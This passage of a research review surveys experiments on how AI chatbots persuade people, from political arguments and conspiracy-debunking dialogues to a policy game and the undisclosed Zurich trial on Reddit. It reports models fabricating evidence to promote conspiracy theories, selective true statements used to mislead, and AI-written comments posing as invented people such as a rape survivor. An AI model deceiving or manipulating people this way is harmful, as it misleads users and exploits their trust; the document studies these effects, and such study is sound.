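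A better test would randomly assign the number of claims while holding length and speed constant. Some participants would receive long replies with many facts, and others would receive equally long replies that explained two or three facts thoroughly. The 2025 experiments are closer to this design than limiting length is, because their instructions changed what the replies emphasized without restricting how long they were. But the instruction to use facts may also have made the replies more specific or more serious in tone.

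### Confident wording

A rival explanation is that chatbots persuade people by sounding sure. It comes mainly from the newest version, by Liu and colleagues, of the quiz experiment by Schoenegger and others. In that version, extreme words such as "completely" and "totally", which Liu and colleagues call maximizers, accounted for part of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's advantage over human persuaders. Claude used fewer boosters, words such as "deeply" that express a high but not extreme degree, than people did, and boosters did not predict whether participants followed the advice. So even this experiment supports the explanation only for one narrow kind of confident wording.

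The 2026 study did not find the same effect. Its AI persuaders used fewer boosters and maximizers than people did, and also fewer hedges, as Claude had in the quiz. When Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for all three kinds of words, the AI's lead did not shrink.

The difference between the tasks may explain the conflicting results. Someone who can't answer a quiz question has to guess whether the other person knows, and a confident tone is one of the few clues. In a discussion of taxes or immigration, confidence may be a weaker clue because people know that others can be sure and still disagree. The models also differed, and Liu and colleagues did not measure claim density. Claude's messages were much longer, so the maximizers in them may have reflected a larger number of claims.

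The quiz also shows a risk of sounding sure. Claude's lead over human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each later question. The decline came from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. Some participants remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it. Participants followed Claude's advice 72.6% of the time before such an experience and 60.5% afterwards. Sceptical people were more likely to have the experience, which may account for some of the drop, but there was no similar drop with human persuaders. Inaccuracy can evidently reduce a chatbot's influence when people are able to notice it, as they often could in the quiz and apparently could not in the political conversations.

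### How results vary with model and format

A model's persuasiveness seems to depend on its later training as well as its size. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave models of different sizes the same conversational training in 2025, a tenfold increase in computing power raised persuasion by about 1.8 points. But the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size and differed only in their later training. The share of accurate claims was also 12.5 points lower in the newer version.

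In the same UK experiments, conversations were more persuasive than a single 200-word message, by 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 points for GPT-4.5. The conversations averaged seven turns, so they probably contained far more text than the single message. They may have been more persuasive because the model could answer what the listener said, or because it had room for more arguments. In two American studies, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for messages that drew people into an interaction over a generic message.

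*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (December 2025) pools earlier comparisons of models with people. It expresses each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. Its 12 estimates from seven studies average 0.02 in favour of the models. But about three quarters of the variation between the estimates reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance.

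Taken one at a time, neither the model, the format nor the topic reliably explained these differences. When all three were included in one calculation, conversations did better than single messages by 0.49, and GPT-4 models did better than Claude 3 models by 0.24. The older GPT-3 models also did better than GPT-4 in this calculation, although they had done worse in the simpler comparison.

A reversal like this suggests that the data can't separate the factors. The calculation estimates six numbers from 12 results and, according to the meta-analysis, may fit chance patterns. The studies also don't vary model, format and topic independently. All the GPT-3 results come from single messages and all the Claude results from conversations. Only GPT-4 appears in both formats, and its conversations were about politics while its single messages were about health. The UK experiments give better evidence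 about format, because the same model argued in both formats and participants were randomly assigned to one.

The near-zero average also comes from older studies. The search for them ended in May 2025, the newest model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and seven of the 12 estimates come from single messages, most of them shorter than 200 words. The 2026 study tested newer models in long conversations and told them to use as many facts as they could. A chatbot's speed gives it the greatest advantage over a person under these conditions.

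## Experiments on answers fitted to the person's own reasons

A chatbot could also persuade by fitting its argument to the listener, in at least three ways. It can answer a reason the listener has stated, such as a care worker's objection that robots will frighten residents with dementia. It can adapt to a profile, so if it knows only that the listener is a 58-year-old conservative, it might stress the savings for taxpayers. Or it can infer and address an unstated concern, such as the care worker's fear of losing their job. Researchers call all three "personalised" or "tailored", but a chatbot may be good at one and bad at another.

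### Answering a stated reason

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they thought supported it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory in a three-round conversation, answering the evidence the participant had given. Because it was given this evidence, the model had the participant's main objections to its position before the conversation started. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated.

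Participants rated their belief in their theory from 0 to 100, and their ratings fell by about 20% of the original value, so a person who started at 80 would typically finish at about 64. The reduction was still there two months later, and it also occurred in people with deeply entrenched beliefs. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. These claims were much more accurate than those of the most persuasive chatbots in the British political experiments, probably because investigators have spent decades collecting evidence about well-known conspiracy theories.

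In 2026, *Science* warned readers about problems with the study's data. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a code-merging error had added extra rows to the public dataset. The corrected analysis includes 2,044 believers with complete ratings and still gives a reduction of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that two independent experiments with students at Dartmouth College had reproduced the results.

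Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, used a similar procedure within days of two shootings: the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. A participant might suspect that the attack on Trump was faked because officials have explained so little. The table shows a shortened answer to this suspicion, put together from sentences the chatbot wrote in several conversations.

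| What the chatbot wrote | Type of reply |
|---|---|
| "It's completely understandable" to be sceptical about an event like this | An acknowledgement, which is polite but concedes nothing about the theory |
| "there's no evidence to suggest he was part of a larger conspiracy" | At most a weak rebuttal, since it points to missing evidence for the theory and gives none against it |
| People should distinguish "the absence of complete transparency and the presence of a deliberate cover-up" | An undercutter: officials may not have explained everything, but that does not show a plot |
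| "What kind of evidence would support or challenge your suspicions?" | A critical question, which asks the participant to defend the theory |
| "Focusing on unfounded theories disrespects the victims and their families." | No answer to the objection, since a theory can be disrespectful and true |

The undercutter is probably the most useful of these replies, because it requires no facts about the gunman and the public knew almost none. In conversations about Trump, the chatbot used reasoning and evidence less than it did with older conspiracy theories, and more often urged caution, recommended credible sources and asked open questions. The public knew more about Kirk's killer, and in conversations about Kirk the chatbot relied on evidence about as much as it did with older theories.

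### Facts, rapport and fit

Costello, Rabb and colleagues also tested whether a conversation was necessary. Some participants read a list of 15 checked facts about the shooting instead of discussing it with the chatbot. A control group debated with the chatbot whether cats or dogs make better companions.

Compared with the debate about pets, the conversation about the shooting reduced participants' belief in their own theory by 7.0 points for Trump and 7.5 for Kirk, while the list of facts reduced it by only about one point. Facts that don't address a person's reasons seem to do little. But the conversation also lasted about seven minutes, built some rapport and let participants raise new objections, so its larger effect may not come only from fitting the answers to their reasons.

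If the conversation's advantage over the list came from fitting answers to the participant's own reasons, it should have been larger for the participant's own theory than for the general suspicion of a cover-up. In the Trump experiment, the advantage was 5.6 points for the theory and 3.2 for the general suspicion. In the Kirk experiment, the difference was small (6.5 and 5.9). The conversation also did not reliably raise trust in the official explanation of either event more than the list did.

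*Just the facts* reports an experiment in which 1,297 people each had one of eight versions of the conspiracy dialogue with GPT-4. Belief still fell when participants knew that the chatbot wanted to change their minds, when they had to debate it, and when its answers were concise. It also fell when the chatbot offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade, which would have left little room for building rapport. The only version that had no effect was the one in which the chatbot tried to persuade people without giving counterevidence.

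As in the election experiments without facts, removing the counterevidence also removed most of the answers to people's reasons. Each version also had only about 160 people on average, too few to detect small differences. The experiment therefore shows that facts can work without much rapport, but it does not rule out that rapport helps too. Participants who felt persuaded mostly credited the chatbot's evidence, although people may prefer that explanation to admitting they liked its tone.

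Two other experiments make it less likely that the effect depends on an unusual audience or on trust in machines. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a study of 955 people, found that the dialogues also reduce belief when participants think the chatbot is a human. In *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet talked to American adults who believed such a theory. Their belief fell substantially compared with the control groups, and those who had started with an unfavourable view of Jews came to view them more favourably. This was a hard test because prejudice and group identity may support these beliefs as much as evidence does.

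The studies support answering a person's stated reasons with facts, but they do not show how much it helps to fit the facts to those reasons. To test this, researchers could show some participants counterarguments written for someone who believed the same theory for different reasons. If these worked equally well, the quality of the evidence would matter more than the fit.

### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

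A chatbot can also use a person's reasons to strengthen a false belief. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check classified about nine in ten of the theories as false.

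The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o, and the fourth compared four newer models. The table shows the average change in belief. It leaves out GPT-5.2, which mostly refused to promote the theories.

| Model | Change when promoting the theory | Change when debunking it | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
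| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o with an instruction to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

When models were free to make things up, debunking was not consistently more persuasive than promoting. For the first two versions of GPT-4o, the difference between the two could be due to chance. Claude and Grok changed people's beliefs slightly more when promoting, and Gemini changed them more when debunking. Making more false claims did not obviously help. Of the three newer models in the table, Claude made the fewest false claims and raised belief the most.

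In the first experiment, debunking produced large shifts in belief more often than promotion did, a difference that the averages do not show. When the model debunked their theory, 16% of participants moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it promoted the theory. Debunking more often led people to abandon the theory, while promotion more often persuaded them that it might be true.

Participants in that experiment also rated the promoting chatbot's arguments as stronger, more informative and less adversarial. The participants had chosen theories they found at least partly credible. A chatbot that promotes such a theory can agree with the person's reasons and add to them, whereas one that debunks it has to find fault with them.

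The instruction to be accurate cut the effect of promotion by nearly two thirds but left debunking about as effective as before. Promotion became less effective partly because, in about 15% of conversations, the model did not argue for the theory as instructed and often ended up arguing against it. Participants in these conversations became 14.4 points less convinced on average. When the model did argue for the theory, its arguments had only 64% of their usual effect. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues attribute the decline largely to the model's failure to comply, but by a rough calculation from their figures, weaker arguments explain slightly more than half of it.

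Accurate claims still increased belief somewhat. Someone can mislead by carefully selecting true statements, which the researchers call paltering. For instance, a chatbot defending the theory that aircraft spray the public with chemicals could truthfully mention that governments have seeded clouds to make rain, and a fact-checker who examined only that sentence would find no error.

Even without an accuracy instruction, GPT-5.2 behaved much as GPT-4o did with one. When assigned to promote a theory, it argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and refused to take part in another 15.6%. Belief in the theories fell by 14.0 points on average. The other three newer models promoted the theories in at least 88% of conversations, so the result reflects how OpenAI built this model rather than a limit shared by all advanced models.

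The increases in belief were also reversible. One participant's confidence in the theory about aircraft rose from 49 to 99 after standard GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence. It fell to 10 after a second conversation, in which the model rebutted the false claims, explaining for example that the trails in the sky are condensation. This case was extreme, but corrections after the first experiment also left average belief 5.8 points below its starting level. However, these corrections came immediately and addressed exactly what the first chatbot had said, and a person who meets such a chatbot in everyday life may never receive one like that.

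### Adapting to a profile

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) studied a chatbot that was given personal details about its opponent but not the opponent's reasons in advance. They held 600 short debates with 900 participants on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each participant defended an assigned position against either GPT-4 or another person. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

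Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. GPT-4 with personal details had 81.2% higher odds of producing greater agreement with its side than a human opponent without them. The researchers convert this into the study's best-known figure:

1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 64.4%

The 64.4% figure compares people who debated GPT-4 with people who debated a human. If we take one person from each group and one of them ends up agreeing more with their opponent than the other does, it will be the person who debated GPT-4 in 64.4% of cases. This is different from GPT-4 persuading 64.4% of its opponents. In every condition except this one, participants tended to move towards the side they had been defending. Part of GPT-4's advantage may therefore be that it prevented this shift.

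It is less certain whether the personal details helped. GPT-4 without them did not reliably beat human opponents. The original paper also reported that GPT-4 was significantly better with the details than without them, but Salvi and colleagues withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* (2026) because of a calculation error. The estimated advantage from the details is still large, at 48.7% higher odds, but the margin of error runs from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher, so the experiment was too small to settle the question.

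GPT-4's debate texts also looked much the same with and without personal details about the opponent on measures such as analytical language, emotional tone and ease of reading. These measures could miss a well-chosen example, but a profile may also be of little use. Someone's age and party give only a rough idea of what they think about school uniforms, and almost no idea of why they think it.

In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) restate their earlier finding that fitting political messages to readers' demographic attributes did not make the messages more persuasive. They caution that they tested only one model and one way of instructing it, and think later experiments may find an advantage.

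In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of fitting a chatbot's answers to the person, in a study of 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 American election. One chatbot fitted its answers to the information behind a participant's claim, and the other to the participant's values. Both reduced confidence in the claim more than a plain statement that it was wrong, and their effects did not differ significantly. Both chatbots also fact-checked the participant's specific claim, so fitting answers to values may have worked only because the chatbot was also answering a stated reason.

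### Inferring what the listener has not said

When someone's need is unstated, a persuader has to find out what they know and want before deciding what to say. Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to understand people's behaviour in terms of their beliefs and wishes. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, can use theory of mind to plan how to change someone's choice.

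They designed a game in which a persuader tries to make a target choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal may affect three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine facts about these effects, while the target is missing four of them.

Suppose the persuader wants proposal A, and the target values safety, speed and trust and initially prefers C. The persuader can win by revealing that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety. But if the persuader adds that B increases both speed and trust, the target will choose B. Two of the nine facts are necessary, two are harmful and five make no difference.

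A persuader who reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with a probability of

P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first part is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the part in brackets is the chance of then including both necessary ones. Stating more facts raises the second chance but lowers the first, so the combined chance peaks at 7.5%, with six facts.

In the first experiment, the target was a program that chose strictly according to its values and the facts it had. It answered questions honestly but never volunteered information. In the second, people played the target with assigned values, and in the third, they acted on their own values. The persuader either saw what the target knew and valued or had to find out. In the third experiment, the persuader saw the target's answers to a survey. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's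 proposal.

| Target | Persuader | Had to find out | Could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Rational program | People | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with assigned values | People | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| People with their own values | People | 37% | 54% |

Against the program, o3 could usually pick the right facts if it could see what the target knew and valued, but it failed when it had to find this out by asking. When it had to ask, o3 revealed 5.3 facts per game after asking 4.7 questions, while people revealed 2.5 facts and asked 6.1 questions. The formula gives a 7.4% chance of winning with five random facts, so o3 did no better than a persuader who picks facts at random.

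In the third experiment, o3 won 66% of its games and people won 45%, averaged across both conditions. When the persuader had to find out what the target valued, o3's lead could have been due to chance. Most of the overall lead comes from the other condition, where o3 already had the target's survey answers and won 17 of only 18 games. Its success there is closer to answering stated reasons than to inferring unstated ones. The researchers also excluded more than half of the games they collected, mostly because the target's first choice did not match the values in the survey.

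The first experiment's results probably differed from those of the later ones mainly because unnecessary facts hurt o3's chances with the program, while people tolerated them. In the third experiment, when o3 had to find out what people valued, it revealed 5.1 facts per game and asked only 0.6 questions. Revealing about that many facts had failed with the program but often worked with people. Moore and colleagues calculated that, given the facts from each conversation in the third experiment, the program would have chosen o3's proposal in 12% of games, compared with the 66% that o3 actually won.

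People also helped o3 in ways that the program could not. They said what they wanted without being asked, for example by asking which option was best for the environment, which made up for o3's lack of questions. If two proposals seemed equally good, the program always kept its first choice, whereas people could switch to the one the persuader wanted. In the second experiment, people's choices were practically never worse for them than the program's would have been, so o3 did not simply exploit their mistakes.

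Finally, the program's values were fixed, but people can change their minds about what matters. In one conversation, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems. An argument like this can make a less safe proposal more attractive without adding any facts about the proposal. The argument is also general, since o3 could have used it on anyone who cared about safety.

The results fit the evidence from larger experiments that chatbots persuade by making many claims. A chatbot that makes enough claims will often mention something that matters to the listener without first identifying it. But Moore and colleagues did not vary the number of facts at random, so they cannot show that the number itself persuaded anyone.

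o3 may have failed against the program because it struggled to plan over several steps, or to deal with a partner that gave it so little help, so the failure does not prove that o3 has no model of other minds. Newer models may do better, especially if developers train them to ask questions first, as the persuader in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* learned to do.

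## How people argue back, and what is seen outside experiments

People who played the proposal game helped o3 by telling it what they wanted. But listeners can also make persuasion harder by objecting, because they have to think of reasons for their own view and may end the conversation more attached to it than before.

### Why people argue less with a chatbot

In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) describes a series of experiments, run with a colleague named Jung, in which participants chatted about questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were chatting with another participant and others with an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies, with instructions to argue against the participant's initial view. Any difference between the groups therefore came from what participants believed about their partner.

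Participants who thought they were talking to an AI openly disagreed less often. They used fewer negations and fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own view. They were also more persuaded. Tomaino does not say how large these differences were, so it is unclear how they compare with the attitude shifts in the political experiments.

Tomaino proposes that people argue back less with an AI because they enjoy changing someone's mind and see little point in arguing with a partner whose mind won't change. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people. Many said that an AI can't really hold an opinion, or that its position is hard-coded. Suppose someone who prefers morning exercise hears that evening exercise relieves stress. They might answer a human partner that it is easier to get motivated in the morning, which gives them another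 reason to keep their view. They are more likely to leave the point unanswered if it comes from an AI.

Arguing less could also be a result of persuasion, since people who already agree have little to object to. Three variations on the experiment make this unlikely to be the full explanation. Participants argued more, and the AI's advantage shrank, when the researchers told them that the AI could be persuaded. The same happened when participants had the goal of persuading their partner. When participants received a single message that they could not reply to, the AI lost its advantage over a human. If people just trusted an AI's arguments more, that advantage should have remained. The first variation is harder to interpret, because an AI that can be persuaded may also seem less sure of its facts.

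Many chatbots are easy to persuade, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 was when it had to defend assigned positions. Others resist, and MIT Sloan, a business school, reports that the more consultants at Boston Consulting Group challenged a language model's advice on a business case, the harder it defended its original answer. The participants who called an AI's position fixed were also right in one sense, because a chatbot that concedes a point to one user will normally give the next user the same answer as before.

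Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek offer a different explanation (reported in Stanford, 2025). They found that people were more open to hearing opposing policy positions from an AI because they thought it had no bias or intent to persuade and had access to a lot of information. This may explain why people listen at all. But people can be willing to hear an argument without accepting it, so the finding is compatible with Tomaino's result for one-way messages.

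Other experiments found no benefit from the AI label. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the conspiracy dialogues had the same result whether or not participants thought they were talking to a person. The full title of *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs*, a study of 554 people, adds "Not Because of but Despite Being Perceived as AI". In an experiment described in Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT change your mind?*, people changed their beliefs more if they thought the chatbot was a human expert, but not if they thought it was ChatGPT.

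The conflict may be partly due to who participants thought the human was. Tomaino's participants thought they were talking to another participant, whose opinion about exercise carries no special weight, whereas people may defer to an expert. Participants in conspiracy dialogues also usually write out their evidence before the conversation, so they have rehearsed their case whoever they think will answer it.

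### How people resist a chatbot

Some people argue hard with chatbots. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) gives examples from the published transcripts of the 2024 conspiracy dialogues. One participant told GPT-4 Turbo that it "takes anything that is written out or told to you as the truth". Another wrote, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." A third said they were "not as quick to trust official government sources".

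The first two attack the chatbot as gullible or naive. Wardle and colleagues call this negative anthropomorphism, because these are human failings. Such replies could protect a belief as Gajewska and colleagues' formula describes, since a listener who gives a speaker no credibility can reject all its arguments without answering them. The third is a reasonable challenge to an argument from authority. To answer it, the chatbot would need evidence that does not come from the government.

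Resistance was especially important among the participants most invested in their theory. The quotations don't show whether resistance protected their beliefs, because someone may call a chatbot naive after deciding not to change their mind.

### How a view changes during a conversation

Most experiments ask for people's opinions only before and after a conversation. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, also asked after every message from the persuader, GPT-5. Participants rated their agreement with claims such as "Social media are making people stupid" from 0 to 100. GPT-5 argued for the claim if the first rating was 50 or lower, and against it otherwise. The researchers measured persuasion as

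movement = (final rating − first rating) × s

where s is 1 if GPT-5 argued for the claim and −1 if it argued against it. For example, someone who falls from 70 to 55 while GPT-5 argues against the claim has moved 15 points towards GPT-5's side.

The researchers sorted 84 conversations into two groups. Participants moved by about four points on average in 44 of the conversations and by about 44 points in the other 40. In the second group, most of the movement came early, and participants then drifted part of the way back before settling. The average over all 84 conversations is about 23 points, which is typical of neither group. The averages in larger experiments may hide a similar split.

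The division into two groups is less informative than it sounds. The researchers used k-means clustering, which splits any data set into as many groups as it is told to find, and Moore and colleagues say the groups mostly reflect how much people's views changed overall. The repeated questions may also have affected the answers, since people who rate the same claim six times may settle on a number to appear consistent.

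*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* reports that people who changed their opinions more tended to trust language models more, to be more agreeable and extraverted, and to enjoy thinking about difficult questions. But convictions were somewhat resistant to change even after repeated conversations.

Moore and colleagues also had a language model score GPT-5's messages for appeals to reasoning, emotion, and character or authority. In 32 conversations, participants moved less when GPT-5 relied more on authority, for instance by mentioning what a doctor had said. The same was true in 750 records from the debates by Salvi and colleagues. Appeals to reasoning or emotion had no clear link to how far participants moved. The link with authority does not show that such appeals backfire, because the result for GPT-5 was only just statistically significant and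 GPT-5 may have appealed to authority more when a listener was already resisting.

The study also gives a reason to distrust experiments with simulated listeners. When an ordinary language model played the listener, a program that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false" moved it more than GPT-5's arguments did. In one conversation about internet censorship, GPT-5 moved the listener by less than one point, while repetition moved it by 89.

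Moore and colleagues built another simulator that keeps a network of related beliefs and updates it after each message. Repetition moved it less than GPT-5's arguments did. But it predicted how real people's beliefs would change only slightly better than the ordinary models did.

### Taking part and lasting change

Sheen (2025), in *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, expected conversation to make attitude change last longer. Sheen reasoned that having to reply would encourage people to think carefully about the arguments. According to the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion, attitudes last longer after such thought. However, if people resist persuasion by arguing back, conversation might instead protect their views.

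In the first of two studies, 632 Americans rated their support for a legal market in kidneys on a nine-point scale. Four groups then talked to GPT-3.5, which argued for the market, and participants could reply up to three times. The chatbot cited the benefits to society in one group, argued from moral duty in another, appealed to emotion in the third, and told a story in the fourth. A control group wrote a paragraph explaining their view.

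All four kinds of argument increased support, and most of the changes were still there a week later. After seven weeks, only the story still had a detectable effect. After 18 weeks, when 350 people remained in the study, the four groups combined still showed an effect.

This is weak evidence that the effects of stories last longer than those of other arguments. Only 449 people answered after seven weeks, or about 90 per group, so the other effects may have been too small to detect. The combined effect at 18 weeks fits this explanation, since small effects are easier to detect in a larger group.

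The effect may have lasted partly because few people hear much about kidney markets in everyday life, so participants may have met few opposing arguments in the following months. In the British experiments on better-known policies, most of the AI's effect faded within months.

The thesis also cannot show that taking part made the change last, because no group read the chatbot's arguments without replying. People in the control group had to write down reasons for their own view, which by Tomaino's account should have strengthened it. So some of the difference between the groups may come from the control group becoming more attached to its original opinions.

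Sheen found that people who remembered the conversation vividly had changed their attitudes more, but remembering the argument accurately made no difference. This counts slightly against the idea that the change lasted because people thought carefully about the argument. But people may remember their own thoughts better than the words that prompted them.

Sheen and Tomaino could both be right about the effect of replying. People who reply by working through the chatbot's argument may remember its conclusion for longer, while people who reply by defending their own view may resist the chatbot's. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to restate the chatbot's argument, object to it or only read it, and measuring their attitudes again months later.

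### The Zurich trial on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested chatbots on people who, unlike the participants described above, had not agreed to take part in research. Posing as ordinary users, the researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on ChangeMyView, although the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments.

Some of the comments used invented identities and experiences. One account posed as a male survivor of rape, another as a trauma counsellor, and a third as a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement.

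The researchers compared three kinds of comment. Generic comments responded only to the post. For personalised comments, a second language model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas, the forum's award for changing the poster's view.

The researchers counted a delta as a success. According to their draft paper, about 18% of personalised comments, 17% of generic comments and 9% of comments by the specially trained model succeeded, compared with about 3% of comments by ordinary users. The small difference between personalised and generic comments fits the experiments in which knowing a person's profile added little.

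The comparison with ordinary users is less reliable. Ordinary users choose which posts to answer, and they may write only a line or two or reply after the poster has stopped reading. The invented experiences may also have earned deltas that a chatbot that invented nothing would not have received. A survivor's testimony may persuade a poster who would have no reason to believe it if they knew a program had made it up. The success rate therefore probably overstates how persuasive chatbots' arguments are.

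The researchers disclosed the trial to the forum's moderators, who complained to the university and told users about it in April 2025. The moderators objected that the researchers had experimented on people without their consent, deceived them on painful subjects and profiled them from their posts. The researchers answered that they had checked the comments for harm before posting them, that the study would help protect people from malicious uses of the same technology, and that asking for consent would have made a realistic test impossible.

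Reddit's chief legal officer called the trial "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, and the university formally warned the lead researcher and promised stricter ethical review. The researchers decided not to publish their results, so other scientists could not examine the full data.

### The dispute over real-world influence

The Zurich comments reached people who had explicitly invited others to change their minds. Most people have not done so, and *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) argues that being persuasive is easier than getting these people's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still.

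Experiments, including the one on charity donations, avoid the first problem by paying people to talk to a chatbot. Outside such experiments, few people may agree to do so. According to Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in *Science*, only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk about politics with an AI.

The cost of reaching people reduces chatbots' advantage over other kinds of campaigning. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an estimate of $48 to $75 per voter for chatbot persuasion, compared with $100 for traditional methods. But the same research found that traditional methods currently scale better, so a campaign that needs many votes quickly may still prefer them.

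Lack of trust also limits persuasion. Wardle and colleagues point out that people who think a chatbot is politically biased may resist before considering any of its arguments. Stafford expects that people who have been persuaded will later meet persuasion in the opposite direction, especially during election campaigns, and that the influences that led them to their original belief will act on them again.

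The best reply to these arguments is that people already ask chatbots for information and advice, so a chatbot does not need to invite anyone to a political discussion. Poungpeth and colleagues found that answers to ordinary questions often give reasons for a conclusion or frame it favourably. Huxiu argues that if AI became the main way people search, shop and learn about politics, small effects could add up to a great deal of power for the companies that provide it. The commentary adds, however, that people have often overestimated the influence of new communication technologies.

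Competing messages may also cancel out less than Stafford expects. Kim, Chang and colleagues found that models from five companies gave very similar main arguments on the same question. If chatbots all lean the same way on an issue, consulting a second one will do little to correct the first.

A sceptic can still ask which election or public debate chatbots have visibly swung. But an effect could be real and too small to see in a survey. In a simple calculation,

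average change in the population = share of people reached × average change among them

If a chatbot shifts the ratings of the people it reaches by five points but reaches only 73 in 8,000, the population's average rating changes by about 0.05 points. If it reaches 20% of people, the average changes by one point. A survey of 1,000 people, whose ratings typically vary by about 30 points around the average, has a margin of error of nearly two points, so it could easily miss even the one-point change, which might still matter in a close election.

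Larger surveys would reduce the margin of error, but they would not show what caused a change. People who discuss politics with chatbots probably differ from those who don't in age, education and interest in politics, and they also see other persuasive messages in the same period. Influence may also be hard to notice during a conversation. In the Zurich trial, the researchers reported that no user had said they suspected the research accounts of posting AI-written comments.

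The fact that an effect would be hard to detect is not evidence that it exists. A more direct test would randomly assign volunteers to chatbots that present political questions in different ways, let them use the chatbots for their own purposes over several months, and then compare their views. Random assignment would prevent differences in age or political interest from systematically favouring one group. The volunteers would choose when to ask about politics and would hear opposing arguments from friends and the news, as they do in everyday life.
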